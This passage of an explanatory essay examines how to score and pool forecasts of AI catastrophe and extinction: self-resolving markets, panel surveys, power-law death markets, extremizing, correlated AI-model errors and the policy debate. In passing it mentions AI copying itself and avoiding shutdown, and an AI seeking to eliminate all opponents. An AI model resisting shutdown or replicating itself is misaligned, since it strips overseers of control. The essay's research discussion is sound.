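Under this formula alone, two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two uncertain ones that agree, so a forecaster might exaggerate to push the last person towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the last few forecasters, say ten, and score only the people before them. At least ten people then add their own information after any scored forecast, so an early exaggeration hardly affects the final forecast. An organiser who wanted 40 scored forecasters on average would give the market a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each forecast.

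Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster does best by reporting honestly if the others do too, provided enough people forecast between the scored forecasts and the last one. If everyone instead repeated the same number regardless of what they knew, nobody would improve on an earlier forecast, so the scored forecasters would earn nothing, which is less than they could expect from honest reporting.

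Because their fee is flat, the last forecasters have no reason to lie, but they also have no financial reason to do 20 euros' worth of research, and everyone else's payment depends on them. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort to future work. They suggest that an organiser could put trusted people at the end, but the market would then be no more reliable than those people.

They also leave experiments to future work and say that tests of related methods have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, comparing a self-resolving market, which settles bets by its own price, to a bubble. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy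 doesn't show that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets.

The comparison to a bubble applies best to an ordinary market in which traders profit by selling to someone more optimistic. In the design with a random close, the final forecaster earns the same fee at any price, so they have no reason to keep a bubble going. It is still unknown whether real people would behave as the proof assumes.

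### When everyone makes the same mistake

These payments all depend on what other people report, so they can reward a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose a panel puts the risk of extinction at 1% because of a flawed but widely read study, and one forecaster finds the flaw and concludes that the risk is 10%. If an outcome could settle the question, answering 1% instead of 10% would worsen her expected Brier score by 0.09², or 0.0081. A reciprocal score based on squared distance from the panel's answer would instead penalize her by the same amount for honestly answering 10%.

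A self-resolving market can also amplify a shared mistake. Suppose ten traders begin with a 1% estimate, and each receives an independent clue that is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Together the clues multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, raising them from 1:99 to about 10:1, and the market rightly reaches 91%. If all ten traders instead got their clue from the same essay, they have only one clue among them, which justifies an estimate of about 2%. But if each trader treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, the market will still reach 91%, and the scored traders who pushed it there will make money.

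The proofs for these methods assume that forecasters don't share the same errors. The formal model of reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that its errors are independent of everyone else's. The proof for self-resolving markets requires forecasters to start with the same beliefs and to receive clues that are independent given the true answer. Prelec's method also assumes shared starting beliefs. If the evidence misleads most specialists in the same way, the surprisingly common answer can be wrong.

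Forecasts of extinction probably violate these assumptions, since many of the people who make them read the same essays and surveys. These forecasters may also share errors caused by the way a survey asks for answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Paying people to match others who had the same form would have made the answers on each form more consistent without showing which form was better.

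### Asking a future panel

An organiser can also score forecasts against a later group's opinion instead of an outcome. The later group should know more, like the last trader in a self-resolving market. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, used this method with descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

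The 23% that the average expert gave to rapid progress was therefore a predicted share of votes, but the institute first presented it as a probability. Bouchard compared this to misreading an election forecast. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* calculates how far a forecaster's probability of rapid progress can be from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the forecaster should answer 36%. If LEAP used the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more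 likely result. By the same calculation, a forecaster with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% under LEAP's scoring would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The answers behind the 23% therefore probably mix predictions of a vote with probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can separate them now.

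The institute corrected its report within weeks, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Ezra Karger, who works on both LEAP and reciprocal scoring, defended the choice to ask about votes. A stubborn person who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the rest of the panel will think, and the institute can reward that forecast in 2030. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't explain why the institute couldn't also ask for a probability. The post recommends asking for both.

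Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and the survey offered no option with less progress. Such a scenario might anchor people to higher expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" allows for slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Only an experiment that varied the scenarios could show how much the wording mattered.

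In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach to a similar question, asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert said 80%, and expected the agreement to come in 2050 if it came. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event are easier to interpret, but these still depend on the panel recognising such a system when it appears.

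If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to judge the forecasts. An organiser could instead pay people now to predict the risk of extinction that a panel will estimate in 2030. That would reward people who foresaw how new evidence would change the panel's estimate, but also those who foresaw shifts in opinion that had nothing to do with evidence.

### Nearer questions that bear on extinction

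*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that looked for events before 2030 that bear on the risk from AI by 2100. Changes of opinion were among the most informative of these events. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

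The groups read background material, exchanged arguments and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Over the project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to a development outside the project, the greater attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

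Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the typical pair of worried and sceptical participants, the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

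Simple arithmetic shows why good questions are hard to find. People's estimates today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, because anyone who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. Suppose a worried person thinks a "yes" is 80% likely and would put the risk of catastrophe at 24% after a "yes" and 4% after a "no". Their estimate today should be 20%. If the sceptic also thinks a "yes" is 80% likely, the expected gap between them after the answer is the same as the gap today, as long as the worried person remains the more worried of the two after either answer.

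The gap shrinks if they expect different answers. Suppose the sceptic thinks a "yes" is only 10% likely, and would put the risk at 1% after a "yes" and about 0.02% after a "no". The gap would then be 23 points after a "yes" and about 4 after a "no". If the chance of a "yes" is 45%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is about 12.5 points, compared with almost 20 today. The participants searched for such questions and found none that would shrink the gap by nearly this much.

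The sceptics' best questions tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group's were mostly about research on keeping AI under control. Neither group could learn much about extinction from near-term economic effects or from progress in many of AI's abilities. That is discouraging, because forecasts of test scores and economic figures are the easiest to score, and many of the settled forecasts about AI are of this kind.

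A reward on the nearer question also leaves most of the disagreement unscored. In the institute's example, a worried participant thinks an event is 20% likely by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 25%. An organiser can score the 20% in 2030, but won't be able to tell then whether the 6.2% and 29.7% were sensible. The sceptic might agree on the 20% and still put both of the other figures below 1%.

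METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey of the same kind, run with the institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society, given various hypothetical results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research. Such answers help identify which test results people disagree about, but they are harder to score because only one set of results will occur.

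### Markets on how many people AI kills

*The curve of AI death*, by a Manifold user, tried to estimate the chance of extinction using markets on disasters of different sizes. Winners could still collect on bets about the smaller disasters. If the probability of a disaster falls in a regular way as its size increases, the prices in those markets indicate the chance of the largest.

The post suggests that AI disasters follow a power law, as it argues plagues, wars and financial crises do. Under a power law, the chance of at least *x* deaths is

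*Cx*⁻ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* are constants. Each hundredfold increase in deaths then divides the chance by the same number. Suppose the markets put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 10% and the chance of at least 100,000 at 2%. A hundredfold increase divides the chance by five, so the chance of at least 10 million deaths is 0.4% and the chance of at least 1 billion is 0.08%. For 8 billion, roughly everyone, it is about 0.04%.

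The result is very sensitive to the prices. If the chance of 100,000 deaths were two points higher, at 4%, the same calculation would put the chance of 8 billion deaths at about 0.42%, 11 times the original result. A market with few traders can easily be off by two points.

The assumption of a power law matters even more. A plague usually runs short of people to infect, and a war ends when one side gives up, but an AI that wanted to remove every possible opponent might keep going. People who expect this think AI will cause a few small accidents and then kill everyone, with little in between, as Yudkowsky suggested about the 5% market. The creator of the markets finds it hard to believe in such a sharp jump on the basis of thought experiments. Prices for disasters of 1,000 or 100,000 deaths can't resolve this disagreement about whether the curve continues smoothly to extinction, because a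 sceptic and a worried person could agree on both prices and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The markets' creator also needs a rule for what counts as an AI disaster. A reader asked whether a pandemic would count if it were caused by a bioweapon that a laboratory had designed with AI. The creator hadn't decided, but would consider how badly the staff had blundered, how safe the laboratory had been before and how much the AI had contributed to making the disease dangerous. A trader who expects such a pandemic therefore also has to predict how the creator would judge it.

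Thin trading has also left some prices inconsistent. At one point, Manifold's prices implied a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so a trader could have bought "yes" on the smaller disaster for 55 mana and "no" on the larger for 44, and at least one of the two was certain to pay 100. Evidently no trader had found the guaranteed profit of 1 mana worth a wait of up to several years.

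## Weighting exposed and unexposed forecasts together

Someone who wants a single probability for an AI disaster may have a panel's median, a market price, an insurer's premium and a chief executive's warning, and these will rarely agree. Several formulas can combine such figures. The choice of formula makes little difference on most questions, but it can change the answer tenfold for rare events.

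### Averages, odds and extremizing

The simplest rule is to average the probabilities. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an identity from 1994 that shows why this is fairly safe. If *m* is the average of the forecasts *p* and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p* − *y*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)².

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it gains more when they disagree more. It can still score worse than the best forecaster.

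Another rule is to multiply the odds from *n* forecasters, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, this geometric mean of odds gives 71%, and the ordinary average gives 70%. The two rules differ much more on the 20% and 0.12% that the worried and sceptical groups gave for an existential catastrophe. The ordinary average is 10.1%, while the odds of 0.25 and 0.0012 have a geometric mean of 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%.

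*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the geometric mean is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the sceptics had said 1 in 15 million, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.013%, while the average would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%. This is a problem for forecasts of extinction, because a change in the wording of a survey form alone moved one group's median from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

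The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the others 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of less than 100%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts from an AI system, the geometric mean did not consistently beat the average.

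For extinction, whether the average or the geometric mean is better depends on why people disagree. Suppose either the worried group understands AI correctly and the risk is 20%, or the sceptics do and it is 0.12%. If a reader thinks the two are equally likely, the right probability is the average, 10.1%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups understand AI the same way and each has misjudged the odds by some random factor. After eight weeks of argument the groups understood each other well and still disagreed, which favors the average. But a reader could reasonably think one group is more likely to be right.

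Both pooling rules can give forecasts that aren't extreme enough when forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts saw the same toss, the combined forecast should still be 2/3, but if they saw different tosses that both landed heads, it should be 3/4. Either pooling rule gives 2/3 in both cases.

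The usual remedy is extremizing, which means pooling the forecasts and then raising the resulting odds to a power above 1, to push the probability away from 50%. Squaring the odds turns 70% into 84%. Jonathan Baron and co-authors explain why this often helps in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale have room to go only one way. Someone who means to say 1% can easily say 6% by mistake, but can't say −4%, so errors drag the average towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds. The other reason applies to every pooling rule. Each forecaster holds back because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, while the group together has seen much more.

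*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found it more accurate than several widely used alternatives. That is good evidence that the rule works for news questions, where different people read different reports.

The case for extremizing may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that extremizing is less justified the more information forecasters share, and that the pooled figure should sometimes be less extreme than the average. They also argue for pushing the pooled figure away from the base rate instead of from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, even though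 it is closer to 50%.

For rare events, the combined forecast depends heavily on the starting point. If two forecasters began with the same odds *o*₀ and then found separate evidence that led them to odds *o*₁ and *o*₂, the combined odds are *o*₁*o*₂/*o*₀. For the 20% and 0.12% groups, starting from 50% gives a probability of 0.03%, which is lower than either group's own answer. Starting from a base rate of 0.01% gives 75%, because even the sceptics' 0.12% is above that base rate and so counts as evidence of danger. Neither figure is reliable, since the two groups shared much of their evidence. Extremizing is best used only on questions with enough settled forecasts to show how much of it helps.

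### When a hundred forecasters count as three

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel, but errors that everyone shares don't. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation *k*. The variance of their average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*k*)/*n*. With *m* independent forecasters it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*).

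*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. If *k* is 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent forecasters and 100 people count as 3.3. Adding more people cannot raise the figure above 1/*k*, which is also about 3.3.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people's errors. Spiro also asked three AI models from different companies about 568 settled Metaculus questions, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The 0.77 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured errors against what happened. Two forecasters who both correctly saw a 70% chance would make identical "errors" if the event failed to happen, so part of the correlation comes from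 chance that no forecaster could have avoided. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they share.

AI models agree even more closely on extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question was 0% to 70%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements. If their errors were as correlated as in Spiro's study, all 241 models would together be only as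 informative as 1.3 independent forecasters.

A source with different errors can therefore improve a combined forecast more than many additional panellists would. If 100 panellists' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the error of their average has a variance of 0.307. Another 900 panellists would lower that only to 0.301. Adding instead a single insurer, whose errors have a variance of 2 but are uncorrelated with the panel's, would lower it to 0.266 if the insurer received 13% of the weight.

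The insurer's weight has to be small, however. Giving it half the weight would raise the variance to 0.577, far higher than if the insurer were ignored. The insurer would add nothing if its errors had a correlation of about 0.39 with those of the panel's average, which could happen if its risk modellers relied on the panel's published forecasts.

Experiments with AI forecasters support the general point. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts drawn from five models. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but removing it worsened the combined forecast most, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. They used only 113 questions and report no margins of error.

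*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that in 11 of 16 comparisons, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. A typical comparison had about 70 pairs to choose from, so luck may explain some of these results. Adding more models to a pair didn't consistently help.

### What each source can add

The variance formula covers random errors. If a source is biased in a known direction, a reader should correct for that before pooling. The table collects the evidence on each source's likely bias.

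| Source | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and superforecaster panels | A considered probability on almost any question | Whether a low number reflects research or a habit of using base rates | Too low on AI test scores and revenue; unknown on extinction |
| Play-money markets | How opinion changes from day to day | Much about questions with few traders | Often too high for unlikely events far in the future |
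| Real-money markets | What people think after doing costly research | Beliefs about events after which money is useless | Towards 50% in politics and on long waits |
| Insurance premiums | The chance of a claim in the next year, up to the policy's limit | How much worse a disaster could get | Too high if read without removing the markup; too low for risks nobody has thought of |
| Insurers' refusals | That losses may be correlated or hard to estimate | Any probability | None that a reader could correct |
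| AI companies' leaders | Plans, sales and unreleased products | A reliable probability of disaster | Too early on AI matching people in general; unclear on danger |
| Prospectuses and safety reports | Internal measurements, if outsiders can check them | How likely the listed risks are | Long lists of risks; sometimes understated progress |
| Bond yields | That investors respond to AI news | Whether they expect a boom or extinction | Unclear |
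| AI models | A summary of what people have written | An independent opinion | Towards "yes", and towards published figures |

Having something at stake doesn't by itself determine how much weight a forecaster's estimate should get. An insurer's estimate is useful alongside a panel's because the two are likely to be wrong for different reasons.

### An AI incident costing over $10 billion

Suppose the question is whether a single AI incident will cost more than $10 billion within three years. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

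Suppose a panel of experts gives an event a 20% chance. On similar past questions, events the panel gave a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, so a reader lowers its forecast to 14%. A real-money market prices the same event at 12 cents, and its prices have been about right on questions that take this long to resolve.

Investors can also buy a catastrophe bond that pays a spread of 9% a year and loses everything if such an incident happens. Spreads on hurricane bonds are typically two to four times the expected loss, so dividing 9% by three gives a yearly chance of 3%, or 8.7% over three years.

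The reader gives the panel 40% of the weight, the market 20% and the bond 40%. The market gets less because its traders read the panel's forecasts, so the two are likely to share the same errors. With these weights, averaging the probabilities gives 11.5% and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 11.3%, so the choice of method hardly matters.

The bond's markup matters a little more. Dividing the spread by two instead of three raises the bond's figure to 12.9% and the pooled odds-based figure to 13.1%, while dividing by four lowers them to 6.6% and 10.1%. The pooled figure could still be too low if the risk modellers left out the kind of accident that eventually happens, as insurers did with terrorism before 2001. A panel asked to imagine unusual accidents might think of some that the modellers missed, which is another reason to use both forecasts.

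The reader can also learn from experience which source deserves more weight. Incidents costing over $100 million should be more common than those in the original question, so checking forecasts of them would give an answer within a few years. The original question will also settle after three years.

### Human extinction by 2100

Suppose one group of forecasters puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%. These figures are also illustrative, because the groups that gave them answered a broader question that included the permanent collapse of civilisation.

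The reader has no past record to use in correcting either figure. In the XPT, accuracy on questions that have settled had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so the reader can't use that accuracy to choose the weights. Prices don't help either, because they contain so little information about extinction. The pooled answer therefore depends almost entirely on how the reader chooses to correct and weight the two figures.

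| Weight on the worried group | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The largest figure is almost 90 times the smallest. Asking another hundred people wouldn't narrow the range much, because most of them would have read the same arguments as the first hundred. A reader who has to decide how much to spend on prevention should use the weighted average, since the expected loss is proportional to the probability. But they should state the weights alongside the result, because different weights could produce a very different number from the same evidence.

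### The dispute over using such estimates in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones. Nobody has comparable data or theory for extinction from AI, so forecasts of it are guesses. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

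Data on present-day AI can't supply the missing evidence. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the systems people fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime.

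Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can hide a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never forecasts below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that the other is better.

That figure is so large mainly because they have the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough, of which only about 800 would have true chances below 1%. A more direct test is to take 300 unrelated events that someone gives a 1% chance each. If those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens, so exaggeration of rare risks is detectable in principle. It is harder to find hundreds of rare events similar enough to extinction from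 AI for the result to carry over, and Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right on that point.

The best argument on the other side is that the stakes are too high to leave the probability out. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers typically treat as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. An earlier version of the paper assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, that money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year on reducing the risk, even if people care nothing about future generations.

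The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on the risk. It is 8.3% at a risk of 0.5% and zero at 0.1%, and spending stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to around 0.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them. Those simulations drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so their results don't address doubts that the risk is anywhere near 1%.

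The XPT's medians fall on both sides of this threshold. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade. On Jones's other assumptions, the first figure would justify some spending and the second none. The spending decision is therefore most sensitive to the probability in the range where forecasters disagree. This supports both sides of the argument, because a government can't sensibly ignore the probability but can't get a reliable estimate of it either.

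In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give numbers are still forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and the product manager asks by how much. A stated probability is at least clearer than a word like "negligible", and people can track how it changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some news outlets were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

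That success is weak evidence that forecasters can predict extinction, because they had troop movements to follow and an answer within weeks. The point about hidden forecasts is stronger. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers also made it, commenting that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but better forecasts would not settle whether that principle of government is right.

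They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and their reader adds that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents would probably meet both conditions. It is cheap and would give insurers and forecasters the data they lack on smaller accidents. A ban on training more powerful models would be very costly if the risk is 0.05% per decade and could be well worth it at 3%, so anyone who proposes or opposes a ban has to defend an estimate of the risk.
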